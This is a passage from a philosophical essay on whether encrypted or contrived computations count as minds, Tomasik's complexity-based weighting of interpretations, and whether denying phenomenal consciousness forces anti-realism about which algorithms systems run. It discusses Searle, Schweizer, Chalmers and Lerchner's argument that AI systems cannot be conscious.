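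An illusionist who gets as far as step 10 can question what Taylor infers from it. One commenter compares the encrypted mind with a rainbow. The state of the air and the light determines how a rainbow looks to an observer, even if nobody could efficiently calculate its appearance from the positions of all the particles, and we don't conclude that the rainbow is something beyond physics. Taylor replies that it isn't obvious that the rainbow is hard to calculate, whereas encryption is hard by design, and that the same explanation should cover both cases. But the commenter's main point holds without the rainbow, because one thing can determine another without making it easy to work out, as the product of two large primes determines those primes.

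Taylor wants more because she thinks her experiences must be produced somehow, and she would expect any hard computation behind them to happen somewhere. For an eliminativist, the computer has already done everything necessary. Its circuits carried out each operation of the simulation on encrypted data, without searching for a key. Only an outsider who wants to describe the result in terms of walls, thirst and beliefs has to do the hard computation of decrypting it. If there were also a felt quality that had to match the decrypted description, it would be fair to ask what made it match.

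### What the weights imply

Suppose the key to an encrypted mind has 1,000 bits, and the only copy is gone. A short program can still decrypt the simulation by trying every possible key until it finds the right one. K is the length of the shortest program, however long that program takes to run, so the mapping doesn't have to contain the key. In the discussion of Aaronson's talk, one commenter claims that an encrypted mind is conscious, but that its measure falls exponentially with the size of the key. This would follow if the mapping did have to contain the key, which would add 1,000 bits to it.

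The search program needs a way to identify the right key. Another commenter in the same discussion points out that a computer can't keep running such a simulation without at least the public key. That key is therefore part of the physical system, and the program can check each candidate against it. Even without a public key, the encrypted data would usually be enough to identify the right key. If only one string in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ could pass for a state of a simulated brain, then with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible keys, we should expect only about 2⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰ wrong keys to produce such a string.

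Research on quantum versions of homomorphic encryption suggests that a different kind of encryption, one that hid the information itself, would be impractical. *Limitations on information theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption* (2014) proves that no efficient, fully homomorphic scheme of the kind it considers can conceal the data perfectly, even using quantum mechanics. *Further Limitations on Information-Theoretically Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* (2018) adds that existing schemes that don't rely on hard computations leak information about the data as people encrypt more bits with a key of fixed size. In practical schemes, then, the encrypted data contains the information, which stays secret because of the time it would take to extract.

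Trying 2¹⁰⁰⁰ keys would take unimaginably long. If we think this should count against a mapping, we can instead use a measure from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the length of a program to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes. Searching through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ keys then adds 1,000 bits, about the same as writing the key into the program.

To compare the two measures, suppose that the decryption procedure takes 300 bits. Instructions for finding a key stored beside the computer take another 50, as do instructions for searching through all the keys. The encryption then adds this much to the mapping:

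| Where the key is | Extra bits if only length counts | Extra bits if time counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the computer | 350 | 350 |
| Destroyed | 350 | 1,300 |

If only length counts, destroying the key doesn't change the weight, as Taylor's step 9 would suggest. If time counts as well, destroying the key divides the weight by 2⁹⁵⁰, or about 10²⁸⁶. Even then, the encrypted computer gets far more weight than the rock. If a full description of your brain takes 10¹⁵ bits, a mapping that finds your brain in a rock has to contain roughly that many, while the mapping for the encrypted computer needs only about 1,300 more bits than the mapping for an ordinary simulation.

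The key's distance also affects the weight. A program that locates the key by its position needs about 180 bits to pick out one cubic centimetre within a light year. As the key moves away, this address gets longer, until a program that searches through all the keys is shorter. Taylor mentions a gradual loss of consciousness with distance as a way to reject step 8, but finds it odd because it would make no difference to behaviour. It would be odd if something in the simulated mind were fading, but for Tomasik only the length of the mapping changes, as the address of any object does when it moves away.

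The 350 bits that both measures add for a nearby key are harder to defend. They divide the weight by more than 10¹⁰⁵, although the simulation does the same work and anyone in the room can read the results. Ordinary software would be penalized similarly. A simulation written in Python depends on an interpreter, which depends on machine code, which depends on conventions for storing numbers, and a mapping may have to spell out every layer. Functionalists have usually said that such layers make no difference to the mind. With weights of 2⁻ᴷ, a few hundred bits of extra software could matter more than any difference in how much two minds suffer.

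### One ciphertext, two lives

The search for a key assumes that there is only one to find. Wegloop and Vach construct a case in which there are two. With their simplified encryption, a single number can stand for one bit under the key 3 and for another under the key 5:

| Encrypted number | Under key 3 | Under key 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying 10 by 16 gives 160, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 5. So the same multiplication computes "1 AND 1 = 1" under one key and "0 AND 1 = 0" under the other. With larger keys, one run of a program could simulate a person being asked her name and, equally well, the same person watching a cat play with yarn. Wegloop and Vach argue that if behaving like a person were enough for having her experiences, this single run would have to produce two different experiences,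 even though each would have to be the only one. They conclude that nobody can simulate a conscious experience.

They consider the reply that the run produces both experiences, but reject it because many ordinary physical processes would then produce all kinds of experiences under suitable interpretations. No one could then use a simulation to target a particular experience. Weighting the interpretations helps with this objection. The keys 3 and 5 are about equally easy to state, so both interpretations get similar weights, while a mapping under which a box of shaking sand contains the same people gets almost none.

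There is also a limit to how many lives someone can hide in one set of data. Anyone who has the encrypted numbers and both keys can recover both lives, so the numbers and keys together must contain enough information for both, unless the two lives have a lot in common. A secret key as long as the data removes this limit. With the right key of that length, any string can be turned into any other string of the same length, and one commenter on Aaronson's talk worried that a little computing could therefore produce an enormous number of simulated histories. But a key of that length has to contain whatever life it reveals, just as the mapping for the rock does, so the weights rightly treat the two cases alike.

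### What could select a measure

Tomasik compares his weights to scientists' preference for simple theories, and says that the weights are probabilities in some sense. But a physicist who prefers the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well hopes that it is true. On Tomasik's view, there is no true computation for an interpretation to match, so a weight of 0.999 can't mean that the interpretation is 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, and the preference for simplicity needs some other justification.

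Almond tried to provide one from the point of view of the mind itself. Suppose two simulations of you are each about to open a box. One box contains a red ball and the other a blue one, and you don't know which simulation you are. Someone gradually encrypts the simulation that will see blue. Almond thought you should become less and less confident of seeing blue, since any point at which you ruled it out would be arbitrary. If this is right, the weights determine what you should expect, and there may be a correct set of them. But that requires a fact about which simulation you are, beyond the facts about both computers. Tomasik doesn't believe there is such a fact, and treats this kind of reasoning as a strategy for making decisions.

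If interpretations are weighted by usefulness, search time should count, because nobody without the key could use the mapping to predict what the simulated person will do next, any more than they could use a mapping of the wall. But search time depends on the machine. A quantum computer could in principle search 2¹⁰⁰⁰ keys in about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, which would reduce the penalty for the lost key by several hundred bits. Anyone who counts time therefore has to decide which machines to allow, and it would be strange if the badness of a simulated person's pain depended on whether quantum computers were possible. Counting only length avoids this problem, but it implies that a mind no one could ever detect counts for as much as one whose key is readily available.

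In a comment on *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a reader proposes a measure that makes the choice matter less. He imagines a long record of someone's brain during a second of meditation, and a similar record of sand in a storm. He divides the length of the shortest program that produces the brain record from the sand record by the length of the shortest program that produces the brain record with no input. If the sand record doesn't shorten the program, the ratio is close to 1. If the ratio were close to 0, the sand might in some sense really have been imitating the brain.

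For the encrypted simulation, the ratio is close to 0 on either measure. If it takes 10¹⁵ bits to describe your brain from nothing and a few thousand to extract it from the encrypted data, another thousand for the lost key barely changes the ratio. Changing the programming language also makes little difference. The ratio for the rock stays near 1. So someone who asks only whether the encrypted computer runs your brain to a high degree can say yes without settling how to count time. The two measures give very different results under Tomasik's weighting because each extra bit changes the weight by a factor of two.

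The reader who proposed the ratio was not satisfied with it. He called the choice of Kolmogorov complexity "itself suspect" and thought the records would first have to be in a form people find natural, which makes the measure depend on an observer again. The ratio also doesn't meet Tomasik's needs. He wanted weights that fall fast enough to keep the contrived mappings from outweighing the simple ones when he adds them all up, and the ratio's weights fall too slowly for that. The requirement that the sum stay finite rules out some measures, but it doesn't settle which language to use or how heavily to penalize time.

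Tomasik accepts this. He presents the weights as part of an ethical theory and says we are free to add further conditions. Once someone has chosen the language and how heavily to count time, the length of the shortest mapping is a mathematical fact, and people can be wrong about it. In general no program can calculate that length exactly, so people will often have to estimate it. But two people could know every voltage in the encrypted computer, make no mathematical mistakes, and still give the simulated person weights that differ by a factor of 10²⁸⁶ because one of them counts time and the other doesn't.

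## Whether denying phenomenal facts forces anti-realism about algorithms

Tomasik denies that there are phenomenal facts, and he also thinks that which algorithm a system runs depends on how someone interprets it. These views can look like a package, because if nothing is really felt, it may seem that nothing is left to make one interpretation of a brain the right one. We can write the inference as an argument:

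1. There are no phenomenal facts.
2. Only physics, phenomenal facts or an interpreter's choice could fix which algorithm a system runs.
3. Physics does not fix it.
4. So if anything fixes it, an interpreter's choice does.

The words "if anything" allow for the bare anti-realist, who thinks that people state no fact about programs even after choosing a mapping. Tomasik doesn't argue this way. His essay at Reducing Suffering takes both the term "observer-relative" and the wall example from Searle, who has no doubt that consciousness is real.

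### What each premise contributes

Not every eliminativist accepts the opening premise. Irvine and Sprevak distinguish a group who only want serious science to give up the concept of consciousness, and this group has not yet said which facts there are. They also need a replacement for the word, such as Tomasik's "globally available". To use it they have to know where information goes in a brain, so their kind of eliminativism relies on facts about how brains are organised.

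The list of things that could fix the algorithm looks too short. Piccinini would add the functions of a system's parts, and Dennett would add the patterns that help us predict it. We can include both by counting as physics whatever follows from the physical facts, including a system's history, its surroundings and what it would have done in other conditions. But the more we count as physics, the harder it is to show that physics doesn't fix the algorithm. If physics includes only quantities such as mass and charge, it doesn't include algorithms, but it doesn't include kidneys either, so the omission doesn't show that physics fails to fix the algorithm. If physics also includes all the patterns those quantities form, someone has to show that none of the patterns settles which algorithms are running.

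Even if there are phenomenal facts, they also probably couldn't determine which algorithm a system runs. Suppose a functionalist says that a woman's headache consists in her brain running algorithm H. The headache can't also be what makes it true that her brain runs H, because the headache depends on her brain running H. At most, it could be evidence that her brain runs H.

A non-functionalist can give experience a larger role. Hemmo and Shenker, for example, end their regress of measuring devices at a physical property of the observer's brain, which they identify with her experience. But because that property is physical, a physical fact still selects the computation. A dualist could say that an experience picks out one mapping independently of the physical facts, but she wouldn't need the algorithm to explain the experience.

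If phenomenal facts could not fix the algorithm anyway, denying them makes no difference to the argument. We can delete the opening premise, remove phenomenal facts from the list, and still reach the conclusion from the claim that physics does not fix the algorithm. Searle can use this shorter argument without doubting that he is conscious. Chalmers could give up phenomenal facts and still reject the conclusion, because his account of implementation mentions only causes and the labels we give to physical states.

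The argument therefore depends entirely on the claim that physics does not fix the algorithm, which can mean two things. It may mean only that physics doesn't single out one algorithm. This is true of Shagrir's gate, which computes AND with one threshold and OR with the other. But physics fixes what the gate computes with each threshold and rules out XOR under every threshold. A realist can say that the gate computes both functions and that we choose only which one to mention.

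The conclusion requires the stronger claim that physics doesn't fix even a limited set of algorithms. To establish this, someone would have to show that the only reason to restrict mappings as Chalmers or Piccinini does, rather than allow any mapping as Putnam does, is that the restrictions suit us. Nobody has shown this, but realists haven't agreed on a set of conditions either.

### A reason that eliminativism removes

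Even so, the two views are connected. Chalmers says that whether something has a mind can be an objective matter only if there is an objective way to tell good mappings from bad ones. A functionalist who believes in phenomenal facts can use the woman with the headache to argue that there is such a way. On this argument, her head hurts whatever anyone else says about her, and it hurts because of the algorithm her brain runs, so her brain runs that algorithm whatever anyone else says. If a philosopher finds a mapping on which her brain runs the algorithm of someone enjoying a warm bath, her headache is a reason to deny that this mapping is as good as any other.

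An eliminativist can't use this argument, because it starts from phenomenal facts, which she denies. But losing the argument doesn't give her a reason to deny that there are facts about which systems run which algorithms, and other evidence may support them. For example, we can predict a laptop's next chess move from its program, but we can't predict anything about a wall by interpreting it as a dog.

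The headache may show that the woman's brain runs the headache algorithm independently of any interpretation, but it doesn't show that her brain runs no other algorithm. If it also ran the warm-bath algorithm, a second subject might be feeling a warm bath, and she would have no way of noticing. Chalmers accepts that one machine could have two minds. To rule out the second subject, a realist needs another premise, perhaps that it is absurd to think brains are full of hidden subjects.

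Tomasik can be much more relaxed about such cases. He imagines three copies of an uploaded person running, one in a blue room and two in red rooms, none of which can see the colour of its room. If they have to bet on the colour, they should bet on red, since two of the three will then win. But under contrived mappings, the same person's algorithm is also running in the walls of the building. Tomasik sees no right answer to whether the uploaded person should count those copies as herself. His reason for leaving them out of the bet is practical. The mapping doesn't predict what the walls will do next, so the walls won't carry out her decision. But someone who is sure that she is having one definite experience will think there must be a fact about which of these systems, if any, is having it.

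Eliminativism therefore permits anti-realism about algorithms without forcing it. Let F stand for functionalism, E for the claim that there are facts about experience independent of interpretation, and A for the same claim about algorithms. The argument from the headache can be written as follows:

F and E together imply A.

So F and not-A together imply not-E.

But F and not-E together imply neither A nor not-A.

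A functionalist who becomes an anti-realist about algorithms must also give up interpretation-independent facts about experience, unless she gives up functionalism, as Johnson does with his popcorn example. A functionalist who starts by denying phenomenal facts can still be either a realist or an anti-realist about algorithms. An eliminativist who is a realist about algorithms can even share Tomasik's relief about the unused branches of a program.

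### Explaining why people believe in qualia

The best reason to think that an eliminativist needs realism about algorithms is her own account of why people believe in qualia. *No ghost in the machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats consciousness as an ordinary scientific topic, like the mechanisms of life, but accepts that someone has to explain why so many people believe in a hard problem. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik says that we could trace "exactly what algorithmic steps led up to that conclusion". He also quotes the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who says that when someone looks at a red apple, her brain computes information about the colour, about herself and about a property of subjective experience that could not physically exist. Other parts of her brain then use this information to conclude that she is experiencing red.

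If there is no fact about which algorithm a brain runs, the eliminativist's explanation of the illusion of experience faces a problem. Under one mapping, the brain concludes that it is having an experience. Under others, the same activity leads it to conclude that it has no experiences, or amounts to a game of chess. Under a contrived enough mapping, a wall has an illusion of experience too. Tomasik says that an illusion requires only a false belief or some other false representation. But if having a belief consists in running certain processes, and it isn't a fact that anyone runs them, then it isn't a fact that anyone has the belief the eliminativist set out to explain.

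She can reply that the explanation doesn't have to mention algorithms. Tomasik quotes a 1996 passage in which Chalmers says that we can explain why a person talks about her intense experience of purple in terms of the firing of neurons or, at a higher level, in terms of cognitive representations. The neural explanation needs no mapping to computational states. Tomasik admits that he often writes as if consciousness were an algorithm that physics carries out, which makes algorithms sound like ghosts that inhabit machines. He now prefers to say that consciousness is physics, which algorithms approximately model. Algorithms help us predict what people will say about their experience, much as supply and demand curves help us predict prices. The "algorithmic steps" are then shorthand for a series of physical events that happen whether or not anyone describes them that way.

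This reply answers the charge that the argument against qualia undermines itself. A neuroscientist could in principle trace the signals from the apple to a person's tongue movements as the person says she has qualia. The person's belief that she has qualia, whatever it consists of, is somewhere among those events. If none of them depends on qualia, the eliminativist can argue against qualia without deciding which algorithm was running. Balog would still object that the experience is one of those events under another description, but she could make the same objection to an explanation in terms of algorithms.

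It is harder to say in physical terms that the woman is mistaken. A flow of ions is neither true nor false, so someone has to interpret it as a belief first. A relativist can say that she believes in qualia under the interpretation that best predicts her behaviour, and that this belief is false under the same interpretation. Bare anti-realists can't say even this, because they don't think the interpretation states a fact.

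The physical explanation also covers only one brain at a time. Tomasik describes a fish suffocating on the deck of a boat. Stress hormones spread through its body, and the connections between its neurons change in strength. He also says that its fear system is active, that its brain is broadcasting unpleasant signals, and that it is thinking about ways to escape. These last three descriptions could be true of a creature with quite different chemistry. Without them, we could still describe the fish and a drowning sailor in great physical detail, but it would be hard to say what the two had in common.

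The same is true of the illusion of qualia. An illusionist who wants to know whether an octopus or a computer has this illusion must say what it requires in general, and she can't learn that from a list of events in human neurons. She needs facts about how systems are organised, though Dennett's patterns may be enough. She doesn't need each brain to run exactly one algorithm.

### Schweizer's route to anti-realism

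Schweizer reaches anti-realism about algorithms without denying phenomenal facts. In *Physical Instantiation and the Propositional Attitudes* (2012), he argues that conscious states are actual events, so they must depend on intrinsic properties of the brain. He holds that computation isn't intrinsic to anything, so it can't produce consciousness. He sets out his anti-realism most fully in *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account* (2019), where he concludes that physical computation is a "conventional" kind, not a natural one.

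One of Schweizer's arguments is that a program sets a standard a machine can fail to meet, and that only people can supply such a standard. A chess player who throws her opponent's queen out of the window breaks the rules of chess but no law of physics, and a computer that is set on fire goes on obeying the laws of physics after it stops running Microsoft Word properly. Schweizer imagines a device that adds correctly on 50,000 test inputs, then gives wrong answers for larger numbers because of a hidden mechanical fault. We could say that it is adding badly, or that it is perfectly computing some other function that matches everything it does. Schweizer says there is no fact about which description is right.

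A realist can accept much of this. Whether the device is *malfunctioning* may depend on what somebody wanted from it, but which answer it gives to each input and which part causes the wrong answers do not. She can say that the device implements the function that matches its actual behaviour, and that its owner had hoped it would add.

Schweizer also objects to the requirement that a system would have responded correctly to other inputs. A pocket calculator that accepts only six digits can't add a million to a million, and no physical device could handle every number. He asks how many other inputs a system must be able to handle before it counts as running a program, and thinks any answer would reflect our purposes. This is a good objection to the claim that the calculator implements addition for all numbers, but a weaker one to Chalmers, who deals with finite automata. The calculator can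 implement addition for just the numbers it accepts, and it gets every case in that range right.

Schweizer's objection to Chalmers's causal requirement is harder to answer. Turing first modelled computation on a person following instructions with pencil and paper. Each line on the page doesn't cause the next, since the person reads the instructions and decides to write it. Schweizer also imagines a person who tosses a coin before every step and follows the rule only if it lands heads. If it lands heads every time and she reaches the right answer, he thinks she has carried out the computation, though no law ensured that she would.

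Chalmers could include the person in the system, so that her reading of one line helps to cause the next. But he would have to say that the person with the coin didn't implement the program, because the coin might have landed tails. We can describe the disagreement using Schweizer's distinction between performing a computation, which happens once, and fully implementing a formal procedure, which also depends on what would have happened otherwise. The person with the coin did only the first. A realist can accept this distinction too. It suggests that "runs an algorithm" has more than one meaning, but those meanings may still pick out facts.

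Schweizer also points out that physical processes are usually continuous, so we have to idealise them before we can describe them as moving between separate states. An idealisation can leave out a great deal and still be accurate about what it keeps. A reader commenting on *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* imagines an outdoor computer that estimates a quantity by random sampling, using a wind gauge as its source of random numbers. Reproducing the exact run would require simulating the weather in enormous detail, but the reader thinks it is clear that the computer is running a sampling program and that the weather is not part of that program.

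None of Schweizer's arguments depends on whether there are phenomenal facts. He thinks a computational theory of beliefs might succeed. Believing that snow is white is a matter of how someone would respond to many questions, including whether snow is green, so it makes sense to describe the belief in terms of what she would do. He thinks a headache is different because it happens at a particular time.

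### Who holds which view

Philosophers have defended all four combinations of views about experience and algorithms:

| Are there phenomenal facts? | Are there facts about algorithms that don't depend on interpretation? | Who thinks so | Main reason for the view of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Chalmers | A system's causal structure either mirrors the algorithm's structure or doesn't. |
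| Yes | No | Searle, Schweizer, Johnson | Physics doesn't determine which states count as which symbols. |
| No | Yes, about which patterns are present | Dennett | Some descriptions help anyone who uses them to predict what a system will do. |
| No | No, apart from the laws of physics themselves | Tomasik | Every system runs many computations under different interpretations. |

Dennett belongs with the realists in the table because, like Chalmers, he thinks some claims about what a system computes are false however anyone interprets the system. He does say that when two descriptions of a device as a Turing machine work equally well, there is no answer to which machine it really is. But this doesn't put him in Tomasik's row, because a realist needn't believe that each system runs exactly one algorithm. If that were required, Chalmers wouldn't be a realist either, since he thinks his desktop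 computer runs many at once.

Schweizer recommends a "computational stance", in which we treat a machine as if it had computational states because doing so helps us predict it. He says that nothing prevents us from treating a stone in the same way. He agrees with Dennett that success in prediction is objective, but Dennett counts it as a reason to call a pattern real, while Schweizer says it shows only that an interpretation is useful. Their disagreement is partly about the word "real".

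Tomasik is also closer to Dennett than the table suggests. He thinks the difference between good interpretations and joke ones is easy to see from the outside, and he explains it by what they help us predict. But the two still disagree on substance. Tomasik gives even joke interpretations a tiny moral weight, whereas on Dennett's test a wall contains no pattern of a dog's thirst, so there is no thirst to give weight to.

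### Tables, kidneys and algorithms

Tomasik replies to Bishop that tables are still a matter of shape even though any large block of marble contains a table's shape. We call something a table when it is natural to see it as one, and he says that, in the same sense, "algorithms are what we take them to be."

A realist about algorithms can use the comparison too. The fact that a sculptor could carve a table out of marble doesn't make anyone doubt that there is a table in the kitchen, so Searle's wall shouldn't make anyone doubt that a laptop is running a chess program. Tomasik calls tables fictions as well, so he treats the two cases alike. But then his anti-realism about algorithms is no more alarming than anti-realism about furniture, and a person who is content to say that tables exist could say the same about running programs.

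Tomasik argues that strained interpretations are a problem for nearly every high-level concept. Some philosophers identify pain with the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, rather than with an algorithm. But if only the structure of the fibres matters, we can find that structure in any chunk of matter by imagining the right boundaries. If the fibres must also contain carbon and the other elements of living tissue, we can still find them in a muscle by pretending that its atoms are in different places. We can rule that out by requiring the right atoms in the right places, but then nothing with a different chemistry could be in pain. Tying a concept more closely to physics rules out more strained interpretations but increases the risk of excluding cases that matter.

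He also considers a loose definition of reinforcement, on which a system does something and then does it more. A falling ball fits because it falls faster and faster. A ball that hits the ground after five seconds and lies still fits only if we define its behavior as "falling before five seconds or lying on the ground afterwards" and say that it does this more the longer it stays on the ground. The second interpretation is plainly worse, though both balls obey the same laws. But few people would say that even the falling ball has learned anything, so ruling out strained mappings isn't enough if the definition of the algorithm is too broad.

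Searle would reject the comparison with tables, because he thinks computers differ from ordinary functional objects. Carburettors can be brass or steel, but they have to mix fuel with air, so nobody claims that one could be made of pigeons. Yet the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wrote that a group of pigeons could be trained to peck as a Turing machine. According to Searle, the difference is that we define carburettors by their physical effects and computers by the 0s and 1s we assign to them. Schweizer makes the same point about kidneys, which have to filter waste from blood whatever anyone thinks of them. Similarly, a table has to hold things up, which the table inside the marble can't do.

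This objection is strong if any mapping will do, but weaker if we accept Chalmers's conditions, which require the pigeons to peck in the right order whenever they receive the right signals. An untrained flock won't do that. To run the program, the parts must have some physical effects on one another, though it doesn't matter which. Algorithms still differ from kidneys, because relabelling voltages can turn an AND gate into an OR gate, but relabelling blood can't turn a kidney into a lung. Which algorithm a system runs therefore depends more on our choices than whether an organ is a kidney, but much less than Searle's wall example suggests.

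A realist about experience has another objection, which would apply even if algorithms were exactly like tables. *Consciousness Realism* (Vinding 2016), a reply to Tomasik, says that being tortured feels like something to the victim, and that no observer can change this by interpreting it differently. Being a table is different, because people can agree to call a boulder a table. Vinding also compares experience with physical pressure. A computer simulation of a gas under high pressure contains no high pressure, however detailed it is, and he suspects that a simulated brain may lack experience in the same way.

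*Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* uses this thought to argue against functionalism. It claims that experience can't be computation, because computation belongs to our map of a system and experience belongs to the territory. The author assumes that there are facts about experience, and reports that their confidence that computational functionalism can explain it has fallen from about 80 per cent to about 30.

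An eliminativist can agree with Vinding that no new description helps the victim, because only the words are a matter of convention. Whatever we call her state, the same signals travel along her nerves, she struggles just as hard, and she will be just as afraid of the place afterwards. Vinding thinks that there is also the agony itself, which these physical and functional facts do not settle by definition. If he is right, suffering is not like being a table, and no convention about algorithms could determine who suffers. But he can't use this to persuade Tomasik, who denies that this further fact exists. Tomasik can't use the comparison with tables to persuade Vinding either, because it is convincing only to someone who has already given up phenomenal facts for another reason, such as Tomasik's explanation of why people believe in them.

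## Whether interpretation needs a conscious interpreter

Tomasik says that algorithms are what we take them to be, but interpreting a laptop as playing chess is something a brain does. If a brain does this by running an algorithm, the brain needs an interpreter too. Suppose Anna interprets a laptop's voltages as chess. On this view, she does so only if Ben interprets her brain as interpreting the laptop, and Ben needs Carla to interpret his. If the series goes on forever, or Carla needs Anna to interpret hers, nothing starts the interpreting.

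The regress assumes that a system runs an algorithm only if an observer interprets it that way, and that observing consists in running an algorithm. Searle rejects the second assumption, because he thinks a conscious person can interpret a machine without anyone having to interpret her. An eliminativist can't appeal to phenomenal consciousness, so she needs another way to avoid the regress.

### Searle's missing user

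In his 1990 lecture, Searle distinguishes intrinsic features, which a thing has whatever anyone thinks of it, from observer-relative ones. Leaves carry out photosynthesis intrinsically. But on his view, a rock shaped like a chair functions as a chair only if somebody uses it or regards it as one. He thinks computation is also observer-relative. He grants that we might discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same form as a run of the text editor vi, but he thinks the pattern is a computation only if some agent gives it a computational interpretation.

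Searle finds a regress in theories of how the brain works. The neuroscientist David Marr described vision as a process that starts with a flat image on the retina and ends with a description of a three-dimensional scene. Searle asks who reads the description. He thinks such theories treat the brain as if a small agent inside were using it to compute, which he calls the homunculus fallacy. Dennett had answered in 1978 that we can replace the clever agent with stupider ones until no agent remains. For example, a machine multiplies six by eight by repeated addition, adds by manipulating binary digits, and manipulates those digits with circuits that only flip between 0 and 1. Searle replies that the circuits flip between two voltages, which somebody still has to interpret as 0 and 1. The user does this for an ordinary computer, but a brain has no user.

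Searle makes an exception for a person who computes consciously. Schweizer gives a set of rules simple enough to follow with a pencil: start at the left end of a row of 1s, move right to the first empty square, write a 1 there, go back to the start of the row and stop. The procedure adds one, so two 1s become three. According to Searle, a clerk who does this is really following the rules, and this explains what she writes. He says a machine that makes the same marks only behaves as if it were following them.

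Consciousness may not help the clerk as much as Searle supposes. In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke imagined someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. He asked what makes it true that she meant addition, rather than a function that agrees with addition for those numbers but gives 5 in every other case. Kripke argued that even if meaning addition had a special feel, she could no more learn from it what to answer in a new case than she could from a headache. If so, the clerk is in the same position as Schweizer's faulty adding device, which fits two descriptions equally well. Searle can insist that the clerk's intention has its meaning intrinsically, but this would identify where the regress stops without explaining how it stops.

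*Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) answers several of Searle's arguments and separates two of his claims. He had long held that a machine's physical states don't settle what its symbols mean. In 1990 he added that they don't settle whether it has symbols at all. Someone could accept the older claim and reject the newer one. For example, nothing inside a machine that follows Schweizer's rules determines whether its marks stand for sheep or for days, but the machine adds a mark to the row either way.

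### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) uses a similar idea to argue that no program could be conscious. He starts from the usual picture of implementation, in which a mapping connects physical states with abstract ones, and argues that the abstract states are concepts, which exist only in a creature that has formed them. On his account, an animal forms the concept of red by experiencing many red things and filtering out the differences between them. A clustering program can group the same things together, but Lerchner says that it finds only an address in a mathematical space, because it has no experience of red that unifies the group. The mapping is then an association in the mind of a "mapmaker", his term for the creature that has the experiences.

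Lerchner accepts that physics alone can make a transistor settle at 5 volts. He calls this discretisation. But he thinks that only a mapmaker can decide that 5 volts is a 1, or that the alphabet has two symbols, and he calls this step alphabetisation. When a wire goes from 2.0 to 2.1 volts, there is a physical change but no change in the computation, because the mapmaker treats both voltages as the same symbol. One series of voltages could also be a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices, depending on the mapmaker's key. Functionalists think that physics gives rise to computation, and computation to consciousness. Lerchner puts consciousness earlier:

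physics → consciousness → concepts → computation

If he is right, explaining consciousness by computation would mean deriving the mapmaker from something that only a mapmaker can produce.

Lerchner also distinguishes simulation from instantiation. A simulation manipulates symbols to track a process, while an instantiation physically reproduces it. A graphics chip can simulate photosynthesis without making glucose, and a mechanical heart pumps blood but doesn't release the hormones that a living heart does. Lerchner concludes that AI systems will not become conscious by growing larger. He thinks giving them bodies won't make them conscious either, because a robot's sensors turn heat and light into numbers before its program processes them. Even a machine with general intelligence would, in his view, be a "non-sentient tool". He allows that an artefact could be conscious, but only because of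 its physical make-up. In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) distrusts sweeping statements on either side, and suspects that "of course AI is not conscious" and "your AI is probably already conscious" are shorthand for moral stances.

*Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the mapmaker is itself part of the brain, and that other software could do any processing the brain does. It adds that the comparison with glucose fails for thought, because processing ideas is thinking, and the results can close a robot's gripper. Lerchner answers that voltages close the gripper and would do so even if the symbols meant nothing. He says that experience in a living creature is a physical state and can therefore do physical work. But a functionalist who identifies the running of a program with physical events in the chip can say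 the same about the program.

Alex Bogdan, quoted in the LessWrong reply, objects that Lerchner treats having a concept as if it already required phenomenal consciousness, which "risks deciding the issue by definition". The objection seems right. Lerchner's main defence of the premise that concepts require consciousness is that without experience a cluster is only a dense region in a mathematical space, and a functionalist might accept that as a fair start on describing a concept. An eliminativist rejects the premise outright, since she holds that people have concepts even though nobody has phenomenal experience.

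Lerchner's paper also answers the charge that the mapmaker is a homunculus. He says the mapmaker is the whole organism, which doesn't choose where to divide its surroundings into separate states, because its metabolism does the filtering. This stops the regress but weakens his case against computers. If an organism's physical constraints can divide up the world without anyone interpreting them, he has to explain why a circuit's constraints can't. He would again appeal to experience, and so rely on the premise that Bogdan questions.

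Piccinini defines computation without mentioning meaning, but Lerchner replies that someone outside the mechanism must still group its stable states into digits. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, trace many of Lerchner's claims to Searle and other earlier writers, and support him on this point. They argue that if two different machines run the same program, the program must be an abstract type that covers both. They add that stricter conditions narrow the type, but a mapmaker still has to identify which machines belong to it. But identifying the members of a type is different from making them members, since two stars can have the same mass before any astronomer compares them.

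### A mapping without a mapmaker

The same point gives an eliminativist her simplest reply to the regress, which is that the regress rests on confusing being relative to an interpretation, in the sense of a mapping, with being relative to an interpreter. The program a rock runs can depend on a mapping alone, just as the train passenger's speed depends on a frame of reference but not on an observer. A mapping is an abstract object, like the table that pairs letters with dots and dashes in Morse code. Any rock that warmed in the right way in the Jurassic ran the flipping program under M, though nobody could say so until someone had described M.

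Searle accepts part of this when he grants that we could discover the pattern of the vi program in a brain, though he would say that the pattern still isn't functioning as a computation. An eliminativist can concede the word "computation" to him, because if pain consists in how signals in a brain affect one another, it doesn't matter whether those signals function as symbols for anybody.

This reply concedes almost everything to relativism, because the contrived mappings exist too, and "the rock runs a program" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a mapping. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that claims about implementation need not be trivial even if every system implements every computational model, because we make them relative to whichever way of regarding the system is salient in the context. That explains how an engineer can tell a colleague something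 useful about a laptop. But it doesn't extend to the Jurassic, when there were no engineers to provide a context that made one mapping more salient than another.

### An interpreter made of wire

We can also describe a physical device as interpreting. Suppose we connect a machine that follows Schweizer's rules to a vending machine that drops one can for every 1 in the row. The vending machine responds the same way to a faint 1 and a bold one, and the cans drop whether or not anyone interprets the row. Likewise, a logic gate in a circuit can give the same output for 2.0 and 2.1 volts. Lerchner would call this discretisation and deny that it gives the voltages any meaning, but a functionalist only needs the gate to respond the same way to both.

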